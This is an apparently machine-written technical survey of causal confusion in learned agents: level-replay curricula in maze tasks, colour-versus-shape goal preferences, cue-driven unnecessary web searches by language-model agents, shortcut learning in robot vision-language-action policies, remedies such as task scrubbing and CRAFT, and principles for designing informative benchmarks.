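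Two practical algorithms approximate this ideal. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) samples levels from the mixture, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret, and trains on those. ACCEL does the same and also makes altered copies of the levels it trains on, for instance by moving walls. In the main experiments, these alterations never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce more distinguishing levels from an existing one.

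In Cheese in the Corner, every version of both algorithms produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best achievable return remained robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested. The lowest share, 0.001%, is about 16 distinguishing levels among the 1.6 million sampled in each cheese task.

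The best achievable return in a level can rarely be calculated exactly, so in practice it is estimated from the highest return the agent has ever obtained there. This estimate was poor in Keys and Chests, because an agent seldom opens several scarce chests quickly by luck, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when using it.

Choosing levels only because the agent scores badly in them also fails. At most values of $\alpha$ in Cheese in the Corner, when the adversary minimised return instead of maximising regret, it filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can score in these mazes, so they have zero regret and the agent learns nothing from them. Active sampling by temporal-difference error runs a similar risk when rewards are noisy.

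Like active sampling in the offline experiments, PLR raises the frequency of rare examples, but it can also draw new levels. ACCEL also makes new mazes by altering a rare one, which an offline learner cannot do without a model of the environment. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed the alterations to move the cheese, ACCEL created disambiguating levels that the original mixture did not contain, and it succeeded even with $\alpha$ at zero.

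### Preferences when training does not decide

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments had no disambiguating examples. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favouring colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same result in a simplified 5-by-5 maze without dead ends. In mazes this small, even a random agent usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so that study plots preference and capability separately.

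In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences on a larger scale. They used PPO to train agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, in random 8-by-8 mazes. Colour and shape were perfectly confounded because the goal always had both. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Copies of these agents then trained on a second goal, which gave another 96 agents. Each agent faced 276 test environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape it had never seen. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 episodes per environment.

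The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players, and fitted the scores on three-quarters of the object pairs. On the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores predicted with 89.7% accuracy which object the agent chose more often.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of Langosco and colleagues' result. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The cross shape had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The outcome depends on the particular colours, shapes and images, so general statements such as "agents prefer colour" seem unreliable.

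The order of training also mattered. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept seeking blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

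To predict these preferences from the training history, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list $w$ of ten numbers and simulates how training would change them:

1. Describe each object by a vector $\phi$ that marks its colour and shape, and give it the value $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects others.
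2. Convert the value into a probability of reaching the object, $P=e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$.
3. For each training stage, adjust $w$ by gradient ascent to increase $P+\tau h(P)$ for that stage's goal. The entropy term $h(P)$ is largest at $P=0.5$ and stops the probability from going all the way to 1.
4. Start the next stage from the $w$ that the previous one produced.

The matrix $S$, the number $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ are the same for all agents. Brown and Young fitted these 57 parameters to the observed choices. Without other objects in the maze, the simulated training raises the goal's value towards $1/\tau$ and then stops. The fitted matrix determines how colour and shape share the increase. For a red cross, about 67% goes to the cross shape and 33% to red. For a red diamond, 56% goes to red and 44% to the diamond shape, which matches the direction of the real agents' preferences.

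The method also explains why a shared feature limits learning about a new one. Training on a red diamond gives red some value, so a red cross starts closer to $1/\tau$ and the second stage adds less value to the cross shape.

To measure the fit, Brown and Young added 190 agents that had trained with an irrelevant second object in at least some stages, and compared predicted with observed choices by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

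| Prediction method | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Latent policy gradients, last training stage only | 0.204 |
| Latent policy gradients, all stages at once | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients, stages in order | 0.151 |
| Feature values fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.125 |

The method comes close to the best result possible for any model that adds up separate values for colour and shape. It also predicted two-stage agents fairly well with parameters fitted only to single-stage agents (0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities). It predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7% of clear cases. This fell to 79.0% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object were excluded, so part of the success comes from predicting when agents reach nothing.

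The order of stages adds little to the average prediction (0.153 versus 0.151), although it clearly affects some agents. Each agent was trained with only one random seed, and all used the same algorithm and type of network.

### A cue attached to search questions

The same design works for language models that learn when to use tools. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained agents by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python code. They attached a cue to every factual question but to no mathematics problem. The cue was a tag resembling a web-index entry in one training run, a tag with the word "reference" in another, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags in a third.

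The agents then received each mathematics problem once with the cue and once without. The table gives the increase in the percentage of search calls when the cue was present, on problems from DeepMath, the source of the training set, and on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. The control agents trained on the same questions without any cue.

| Cue | DeepMath, cue in training | DeepMath, control | GSM8K, cue in training | GSM8K, control |
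|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | +19.9 | −0.3 | +39.2 | +1.4 |
| "Reference" tag | +7.7 | +1.0 | +20.1 | +1.4 |
| Answer format | +21.7 | +1.5 | +9.5 | +1.8 |

With the web-index tag, the agent's search rate on GSM8K rose from 0.9% to 40.1%, but its accuracy barely changed (84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it). Because an agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, a benchmark that scores only final answers would not have detected most of this effect.

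The reverse experiment, with code-related cues on the mathematics problems, produced no comparable rise in Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's competence with each tool. During training, accuracy on validation questions rose from about 45% to 75% for factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% for mathematics, so the agent had learned to search well but had made little progress with Python. When they swapped the cues, search-related cues on mathematics problems had almost no effect, and code-related cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. A cue therefore seems to increase unnecessary tool calls much only when the agent has learned to use the tool well and the cue's meaning suits that tool. The study has only one task that the agent learned well and one that it did not, so other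 differences between the tasks could also contribute.

Their remedy adds a reward term for the choice of tool. Another language model judges whether each tool call was necessary. The agent loses 0.5 points for each unnecessary call and earns 1 point for a correct answer. This reduced the cue's effect to at most 0.3 percentage points in all six comparisons, without lowering accuracy on the mathematics problems. It probably works partly by creating disambiguating examples, since some factual questions contain the cue but do not need a search. However, the judge must already be able to identify necessary tool calls, which is the skill the agent was meant to learn.

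### How many examples are enough

These experiments do not support a single threshold for how many distinguishing levels are needed. With ordinary training, 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, about 1% was enough in Cheese on a Dish, and the other two maze tasks needed about 10%. The absolute number is no better a guide, because some 15,000 distinguishing levels failed under random sampling in Cheese in the Corner, while about 16 were enough when ACCEL could identify and multiply them.

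Much of the variation comes from the learner's preference for the spurious feature. Repeating the dish's position in the observation raised the number of levels that ordinary training needed, and Brown and Young's agents valued some colours and shapes far more readily than others. A designer who reports only the percentage of disambiguating examples therefore leaves out much of what makes a dataset difficult, because a percentage that is ample when the spurious feature is faint could be far too low when it is prominent.

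How much reward an agent loses by following the wrong feature also matters. An agent has little reason to stop heading for the corner if the cheese is only a few steps from it. Brown and Young's second training stage lasted three million steps, but an agent that had moved from blue diamonds to red crosses met no blue diamonds during that stage, so its old preference never reduced its reward and persisted. In the tool-use study, adding mathematics problems with the search cue might not have been enough, because an unnecessary search that still leads to the right answer earns full reward. For offline reinforcement learning, a designer should therefore check the recorded rewards as well as count the examples in which the features disagree.

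## Robot demonstrations with correlated features

Robot datasets often become causally ambiguous unintentionally. Recording demonstrations is slow, so a laboratory typically sets up one scene, fixes its cameras and records a few tasks there. When researchers pool recordings from many laboratories, the background and camera angle predict the task.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million episodes. When instructed in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The spoon and Coke tasks come from different parts of the collection.

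The policies in this section learn by imitation, so the experiments test which features a policy relies on but not how a learner estimates values. Most of the policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually start from a network already trained on images and text. The instruction is a causal feature because it determines the task, but a policy can instead rely on anything in the image that predicts the task.

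### Measuring the correlation in pooled data

Xing and colleagues treat a pooled dataset as an equal mixture of sub-datasets. They write $u$ for the factors that matter to the action, such as the object's position and the instruction, and $v$ for those that do not, such as the viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, they assume that $u$ and $v$ are independent. Any correlation then comes from pooling, and they measure it by the normalised mutual information

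$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

Here $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits of information that one factor provides about the other. The entropy $H$ is the number of bits needed to specify a factor, which is $\log_2 n$ for $n$ equally likely values. The measure is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It is about 0.84 for the partially ambiguous traffic-light record, in which light and tile match in 98% of cases.

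Their first proposition covers two sub-datasets with no object position, instruction or viewpoint in common. The viewpoint then always reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from. This is worth exactly one bit, so $I(u,v)=1$. The entropy of each factor in the pooled data is its average entropy within the two sub-datasets plus the same one bit. Substituting these values gives

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2).$$

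If each sub-dataset has one object position and one viewpoint, all four entropies are zero, so $C=0$ and the measure is 1. If each has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the measure falls to 1/3.

The data still contains no disambiguating examples despite the lower value, because no position from one sub-dataset appears from a viewpoint of the other. The viewpoint still provides the same one bit of information, but it no longer determines the action, since each viewpoint goes with four positions. To reach low training error, a policy must also locate the object.

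A second proposition gives an upper limit on the normalised mutual information between features when the sub-datasets share some values. The limit falls as the shared values make up more of the data, and reaches zero when the sub-datasets have all their values in common. As stated, the limit can be too low. Suppose two laboratories use the same two objects and the same two cameras. One uses the first object in 90% of its episodes and, independently, the first camera in 90%, while the other uses each in 10%. Every value is shared, so the limit is zero. Yet 82% of the pooled episodes pair the first object with the first camera or the second object with the second camera, and the normalised mutual information is 0.32. The proof omits terms that are zero only if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. Laboratories that share equipment can therefore still produce correlated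 features if they use it in different proportions.

Mutual information also does not depend on how far apart the values are, though this distance can affect what a network learns first. Xing and colleagues show that, in a linear model, moving the viewpoints of two sub-datasets further apart increases the initial training signal for the viewpoint, as a larger encoding did for the tile in the traffic-light example. They suspect this is why policies trained on Open X-Embodiment rely more on images than on instructions, since its sub-datasets differ more in their images than in their wording.

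The collection is close to the worst case of the first proposition. Only 165 of its 182,158 distinct tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and 3.7% of sub-dataset pairs share any task.

### Viewpoints paired with object positions

To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues built ambiguous datasets in LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. In each of ten tasks, the robot must put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction names this place. The original scenes contain two bowls, but Xing and colleagues removed one so that the remaining bowl's position is enough to identify the task.

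They then formed two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, and trained one policy on both. Each task had 200 demonstrations, rendered from 50 recorded movements at four random viewpoints each. The tests paired bowl positions from one sub-dataset with camera angles from the other. A policy that follows the camera angle will reach for the place where the bowl was in training, which is now empty.

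The study reports the success rate in the swapped tests and the degree of shortcut learning. To measure shortcut learning, people watch videos of the trials and give 1 point if the robot clearly carries out the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour is ambiguous, and 0 if it attempts the instructed task, even unsuccessfully. The average score distinguishes a robot that goes to the wrong place from one that goes to the right place but drops the bowl.

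The experiments used three policies. Diffusion Policy, which takes only images as input, and MiniVLA, a vision-language-action model with fewer than a billion parameters, were both trained from scratch on these data. The third, π0, is a larger vision-language-action model pretrained on large robot datasets, so its results show whether this pretraining protects against a new ambiguity.

In some conditions, all three policies relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded in the swapped tests. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance and eventually produced some successes. The shortcut score fell before the success rate rose, so a policy could stop following the viewpoint before it could do the task, a stage that a benchmark reporting only success would not show.

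More bowl positions per sub-dataset also helped the two policies that take instructions as input, but not Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suggest that Diffusion Policy had difficulty identifying the relevant part of the image without an instruction. The curves cannot be used to rank the policies because each had its own settings, chosen to show where its behaviour changes.

In one experiment, raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten reduced MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests to zero, because each of the ten tasks had its own viewpoint. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task is 0.46 when two viewpoints cover five tasks each. It rises to 1 with one viewpoint per task, since the camera angle then identifies the task exactly. The number of viewpoints is therefore little help in judging a dataset without information on how they are combined with tasks.

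Real recordings contain similar correlations. In one sub-dataset of Open X-Embodiment, people moving around the laboratory changed the background over time. The recorded task also changed over time, so the background became correlated with the task. In another sub-dataset, the background varied only through occasional lighting changes, which were independent of the task.

### Linking sub-datasets through a shared object

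Xing and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot arm with two cameras. In 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, the robot put a tissue bag on a plate. In another 20, filmed by the right camera, it put a snack bag there. Both bags were on the table throughout, so the viewpoint was the only clue to the task in the first image. After fine-tuning on these data, π0 often picked the bag that had been paired with the camera in use instead of the one named in the instruction.

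They tried two changes to the data. In one, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. In the other, they used an image-generating model to convert every recorded image to the other camera's perspective. The scores come from trials with the cameras swapped, ten per condition:

| Training data | Degree of shortcut learning | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original two sub-datasets | 0.60 | 0.20 |
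| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The synthetic images are disambiguating examples because they show the tissue bag from the right and the snack bag from the left. The third object adds no picture of either bag from the other side, so a policy could still fit every demonstration by following the camera whenever the instruction does not mention the third object. But this rule is now more complicated than following the instruction, because each camera goes with two tasks and the image no longer determines the action. If demonstrations with the third object make up half of each sub-dataset, the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4.

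The extra data therefore made the instruction useful but did not determine what to do in the swapped cases. Success there depended on how the policy generalised, and π0's earlier training on other tasks may have helped. It is unknown whether a network trained from scratch would do as well. The comparison also lacks a policy trained on an equal number of extra demonstrations of the old pairings, although these would be unlikely to remove the reliance on the camera entirely. With so few trials, the difference between 0.75 and 0.55 is weak evidence that linking data works better than synthetic images.

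Covering every combination of ten objects and ten cameras takes 100 kinds of recording. Filming one additional object with all ten cameras adds only ten, which makes it more practical for a laboratory.

Swapping objects can also break a correlation. In another experiment with the same arm, a banana always appeared with a yellow tablecloth and the left camera, and a watermelon with a bare table and the right camera. Xing and colleagues cut the objects out of the recorded images and pasted them into each other's scenes, with the original object as a distractor. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. This method requires software that can cut out an object and fill in the background convincingly, and a designer who knows which objects to swap.

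### Tracing failures to individual demonstrations

A designer who does not know which feature is misleading can start from the robot's failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) uses influence functions to link a trained policy's successes and failures to the demonstrations that contributed to them. These functions estimate how the policy's behaviour would change if a particular training example had more or less weight.

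A designer can then filter out harmful demonstrations or select helpful ones before retraining. Agia applies the method to mixed-quality datasets and to demonstrations with spurious correlations.

Unlike active sampling, this method requires the robot to attempt the task before anyone can choose the data. Someone must record which attempts succeed, but they don't need to identify the misleading feature. A higher success rate after selection is only indirect evidence that the policy relies less on that feature, because removing clumsy demonstrations could also raise the success rate. Distinguishing tests can separate the two effects.

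### New instructions in familiar scenes

Other researchers take models that score highly on a standard benchmark and change what they ask the models to do, rather than building a dataset. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on LIBERO by their developers. In most LIBERO tasks, the scene already indicates what to do, because the demonstrations show few tasks in each layout.

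They first removed the instruction. They then kept the layout and gave a different instruction that the robot could physically carry out, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. They counted how often the robot completed the new task and how often it completed the original one instead. The table gives average success rates in per cent:

| Model | Original instruction | No instruction | New instruction, new task done | New instruction, original task done |
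|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Success without an instruction shows that the image is enough to identify the task and that the model can use it to do so. One group of LIBERO tasks confirms this, since all its tasks share a single scene and no model exceeded about 10% success on them without the instruction.

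However, the removal test can understate how much a model depends on the scene. π0 completed few tasks without an instruction, but with a new instruction it completed the original task in 45% of trials. An empty instruction is an unusual input and may disrupt the model's behaviour in other ways. Changing the instruction is a better test because the instruction and the scene then call for different actions, and the last column shows which one the robot followed.

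Robots may fail at new tasks because they follow the scene rather than the instruction, or because they understand the instruction but lack the skill. To separate these causes, Fang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper touched the right object. They also removed the original task's object from some scenes. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of trials in which the robot touched the right object from 39.0% to 64.4%, and full success from 20.0% to 40.0%. The familiar object's presence had therefore caused some failures on tasks that the robot could sometimes do. But 60% of trials still failed without it, so the scene does not explain every failure.

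### Recombined words and positions

A score far below chance can also be informative. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instructed robots to grasp one of two objects in a simulated coffee-making task. Some instructions identified the object by position ("top" or "bottom") and others by colour ("red" or "blue"). The tests paired these instructions with layouts in new ways. The models had seen all the objects and practised reaching all the positions, so unfamiliar movements are unlikely to have caused the failures.

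In the training demonstrations, the word "red" went with a downward movement. In the colour test, the red object was at the top. The table shows how often each model grasped the right object, in per cent:

| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 | 55.0 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 52.5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 | 67.5 |

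GR00T-N1.6, a model from Nvidia, chose the correct one of two objects every time when the instruction named a position, but only 5% of the time for each colour when it named a colour. A model that could not tell the colours apart would have scored about 50%. The 5% score means that the colour word controlled the movement through its old association with a direction.

Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the upper object whatever the instruction, which was correct for "top" and "red". The third model, π0.5, stayed closer to chance and often stopped early. Xu and colleagues suspect that "red" prompted a downward movement and the image an upward one, and that the two cancelled out, but they did not test this. The averages of π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6 differ by only 2.5 points, although the two models fail in different ways.

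In another of their tasks, the robot packs a burger and then fries, and the misleading cue is the number of burgers left on the table. Every training episode began with two burgers, so a single burger always meant that the robot had already packed the other. When a test began with one burger, the models skipped it and went straight to the fries. The cue resembles the brake light because the robot's own earlier action normally produces it.

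The same task tested new combinations of steps. The training sequences were burger then fries, and burger then drink. The models completed these in 40% to 75% of trials, but completed fries then drink in only 0% to 15%. On the new sequence, they usually began with the burger, as every demonstration had.

### Working back from a failure to its cause

When Xing and colleagues narrow the range of camera angles and keep everything else the same, they can attribute the resulting failures to that change. But their datasets contain at most ten tasks and a few deliberately chosen correlations, so the experiments do not establish which shortcuts matter in a collection of a million episodes, as the researchers acknowledge. The tests of existing models do not isolate the cause of a failure. In the Coke example, the policies may have responded to the camera angle, the table, the lighting or some combination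 of them.

Fang and colleagues test models much closer to those in practical use and show that the failure is common. They attribute it to fine-tuning on few tasks per scene, which teaches the model to associate the scene with the task. This explanation is plausible and fits the results. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model on a control dataset with several tasks in every scene, then repeat the evaluation with changed instructions. Without this test, the model's original training, its architecture and the fine-tuning data all remain possible contributors.

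In an experiment with a real robot, they fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in a scene and on zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. The robot succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 trials, respectively, with ten trials on each of four alternative tasks. A few added demonstrations evidently make a large difference, but they both show that the scene does not determine the task and teach the robot the alternative movement, so the experiment does not separate these two effects.

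The colour test of Xu and colleagues lies between the two designs. Its models are large, but the link between "red" and a downward movement in the demonstrations is known, and the scores of 5% are clear evidence that the models relied on it. The missing evidence is a comparison with a control model trained on red objects that appeared equally often above and below.

### Different models trained on the same demonstrations

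If the dataset alone determined the shortcut, every model trained on it should behave alike. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested this by applying Xing and colleagues' viewpoint design to more models. They trained each on two LIBERO tasks filmed from different angles, then swapped the angles. The shortcut rate is the percentage of swapped trials in which the robot attempted the task that belonged to the viewpoint. The results for the largest difference in angle, averaged over three training runs, were:

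| Model | Success, usual pairing | Success, swapped pairing | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint, while π0 and π0.5 nearly always did. Yet SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of the swapped trials and did neither task properly in the rest, perhaps because the unfamiliar angle made the bowl hard to grasp. A benchmark needs to measure shortcut avoidance and generalisation separately, because a model can avoid a shortcut and still fail to generalise.

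The shortcut rate depends partly on the backbone, the pre-trained network that processes the image and instruction. Replacing only the backbone in SmolVLA changed the rate. Qwen2.5-VL, the backbone with the best general benchmark scores, still produced a policy that often followed the viewpoint.

Earlier robot training also affects shortcut use. In another simulator, the background colour predicted whether to place a block on the left or the right. The standard SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0%, while a version with the same backbone but a randomly initialised action network had a rate of 100%.

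These results suggest that smaller models do not necessarily follow the wrong feature more often. SmolVLA is considerably smaller than π0 and π0.5 and was the least prone to the viewpoint shortcut. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to compression, because robots need fast models with few parameters and low-resolution images. They show that a vision-language model's score on a planning test falls from 40.8 to 33.4 when it shrinks from 8 billion to 2 billion parameters, and that reducing the image resolution lowers the score on a spatial test from 29.5 to 7.5. But these tests consist of questions about images, so they measure understanding rather than reliance on a misleading cue.

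SmolVLA can also learn shortcuts. In a real-robot test, it placed cups on the left or right, and the cup's colour predicted the side in training. It never followed the colour when the pairing changed. When a towel in the background also predicted the side, its shortcut rate was 27.5%, so a result for one cue may not hold for a stronger one.

To find where the cue takes effect, Gerigk and colleagues compared the network's internal state in a swapped trial with its average states in the two training situations. One shares the instruction with the trial and the other shares the viewpoint. They call the difference between the two distances the action margin:

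$$m(x)=\frac{\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h(x)-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the state from which the network computes the action, and $c_{\text{task}}$ and $c_{\text{cue}}$ are the two averages. A positive margin means the state is closer to the situation with the same viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. A developer who knows the two features can compute the margin from the first image of each episode, without running the robot.

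They then blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time and measured how the margin changed. In the early layers of all the models they examined, information from the image pushed the state towards the viewpoint's task. Later layers in SmolVLA used the instruction to correct this, but the correction was weak or absent in the models that followed the viewpoint. A robust policy may therefore still represent the spurious feature internally, as long as that feature does not determine the action.

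### Remedies and the knowledge they require

Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, resembles the adversary that Wen and colleagues used against copied actions. Task scrubbing trains an additional classifier to identify the task from the image features, and trains the image-processing part of the network to change those features so that the classifier fails. The classifier needs task labels but no description of the cue.

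In the LIBERO test, scrubbing reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success rate in swapped trials from 0% to 48%. SmolVLA's success rate rose from 10% to 73%, although it had no shortcuts to remove, so scrubbing must also help in some other way. After training, a simple classifier could still extract the task information from the images. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that constantly changing image features are an unreliable guide during training, and that the network learns to use the instruction instead.

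The method worked less well for π0.5. One of three training runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%, and average success with the usual pairing fell from 66% to 45%. The adversary's strength also needs tuning for each model. Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly by success in swapped trials, which a developer who does not know the cue would not have.

Fang and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and correct its actions as the robot moves. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes one action with the instruction and one from the image alone, then exaggerates the difference:

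$$a=a_{\text{image}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{image+instruction}}-a_{\text{image}})$$

Suppose the image alone suggests moving 4 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 1 cm, a shift of 3 cm to the right. Multiplying the shift by $\omega=1.5$, the value used for π0.5, makes it 4.5 cm, so the robot moves 0.5 cm to the right. With a separately trained model supplying the image-only action, the method raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered the rate at which it completed the original task from 60.9% to 36.2%. The method can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has, and too large an $\omega$ makes the movements inaccurate.

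*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses existing demonstrations to create training examples for combinations they lack. Its simulated task has four cubes and four plates in matching colours. The demonstrations cover only the four matching pairs, such as the yellow cube on the yellow plate, and the tests cover the other twelve. The colour of the held cube therefore predicts the right plate perfectly during training. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of trials with the demonstrated pairs and 8.4% with the others.

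Their method, CRAFT, relies on the fact that the robot has practised every part of the missing combinations:

1. A vision-language model labels each moment of the recordings with the current skill, such as placing an object on the green plate.
2. The policy network forms two internal summaries. One represents the required skill and uses the image and instruction. The other represents the physical situation and uses only the image. The action depends on both.
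3. During training, the method takes an image of the robot holding the yellow cube and changes the instruction to the green plate. Nobody has recorded the right action for this pair.
4. It combines the skill summary from this pair with the situation summary from a recording in which the robot really does place a cube on the green plate. The network then trains to reproduce the action in that recording.

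If the new instruction changes only a later step, the recorded action is still correct and remains the target. Success on the twelve missing pairs rose to 84.2% for π0.5, from 2.8% to 64.3% for π0, and from 1.1% to 72.1% for GR00T N1.7. Training the two summaries without changed instructions gave only 6.1% in GR00T N1.7, so most of that model's gain depended on the changed instructions. Guidance reached 66.5% on this task with π0.5, but only 6.8% with π0 and 4.9% with GR00T N1.7.

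CRAFT needs outside knowledge to resolve a perfectly ambiguous record. The demonstrations alone are equally consistent with a rule that each cube belongs on the plate of its own colour, so the designer states that cube and plate can vary independently and that the steps always come in the same order. The method does not apply where the order of steps changes or a required skill is missing from the demonstrations. Even with CRAFT, π0.5 succeeded in only 62.6% of trials with missing combinations on a longer task, where the robot had to press a coloured button as a third step.

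On a real robot, a π0.5 policy with ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 9 of 60 trials with pairs missing from the demonstrations, while one trained with CRAFT succeeded in 43. In one of these trials, the ordinary policy picked up the blue cube as instructed, then put it on the blue plate instead of the green one. With the demonstrated pairs, each policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials.

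## Design choices that make a benchmark informative

An agent that fails when two features are no longer correlated as they were in the dataset may have learned to rely on the wrong one. It may also have failed because the task is hard, because the altered scene is unfamiliar, or because the dataset doesn't include the reward for the right action in that situation. A low score is more informative when the benchmark's design rules out more of these other explanations.

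In an invented grid-world with three doors, an arrow on the wall points left or right, and opening the door on that side earns a reward of 1. The other two doors earn nothing. The floor colour has no effect on the reward, but in most recorded episodes it is blue when the arrow points left and grey when it points right. An agent could therefore learn to follow either the arrow, which is the causal feature, or the floor, which is the spurious one. In mismatched episodes, the two indicate different doors.

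### A control that differs only in the cue

A control dataset can rule out a lack of data as the cause of a failure if it contains the same episodes and differs only in the cue. In the door task, the designer can recolour the floor at random in each recorded episode. The arrows, movements and rewards stay the same, so a difference between the agents trained on the two datasets must come from the floor.

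A designer can also delete the cue, as Gupta and colleagues did with the tile in Traffic-World. Deletion simplifies the images, though, and the control agent may do better for that reason alone. De Haan and colleagues avoided this problem by using noise instead, but only in their tasks with numerical observations.

Scrambling the cue also has the side effect of giving the control agent plenty of direct evidence that the floor is irrelevant, since half of the episodes are mismatched when the floor is random. An agent trained with a plain floor gets no such evidence. Training both kinds of control agent takes little extra work, and if they do equally well, the choice between them doesn't matter.

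### Proof that the causal feature is enough

The arrow might be too small for the network to detect. An agent would then have to follow the floor, and a low score would result from how the arrow was drawn. The plain-floor agent tests for this, since it can succeed only by using the arrow.

Such an agent also shows what score to expect from a good policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents entirely on levels from their distinguishing generator and used their return as the ceiling, because some of the randomly generated test mazes have no solution. The same approach would fail in the door task, because if every training episode were mismatched, the floor would still predict the right door perfectly, with the colours reversed.

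A reference agent of this kind does not remedy causal confusion, although da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) present one as a remedy in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that also introduces 11 test environments. Their demonstration uses the pole-balancing task CartPole, where the highest possible return is 500. The observation contains four physical readings of the cart and pole and eight added readings that encode the best action during training but become noise in the test. Two agents, StandardPPO and CausalPPO, learn by interacting with the task, using the PPO algorithm. StandardPPO receives all 12 readings, and CausalPPO receives only the four physical ones.

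| Version of the task | CausalPPO, training conditions | CausalPPO, noise in the test | StandardPPO, training conditions | StandardPPO, noise in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 500 | 500 | 416 | 15 |
| Long pole | 487 | 487 | 460 | 23 |
| Heavy pole | 346 | 347 | 490 | 14 |

The survey reports that CausalPPO eliminates at least 99.8% of the drop in performance. But the designers removed the misleading readings from its input themselves, so the algorithm didn't have to identify them and the policy couldn't react when they turned to noise. CausalPPO's scores are best read as an upper bound for methods that receive all 12 readings and have to work out which four matter. In another experiment, da Costa Cunha and colleagues do treat an agent that receives the true hidden variable as an upper bound.

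The comparison lacks an agent trained from the start with noise in the eight extra readings. That agent would have the same 12 inputs as StandardPPO but would have to learn to ignore eight of them, so it would be a fairer control.

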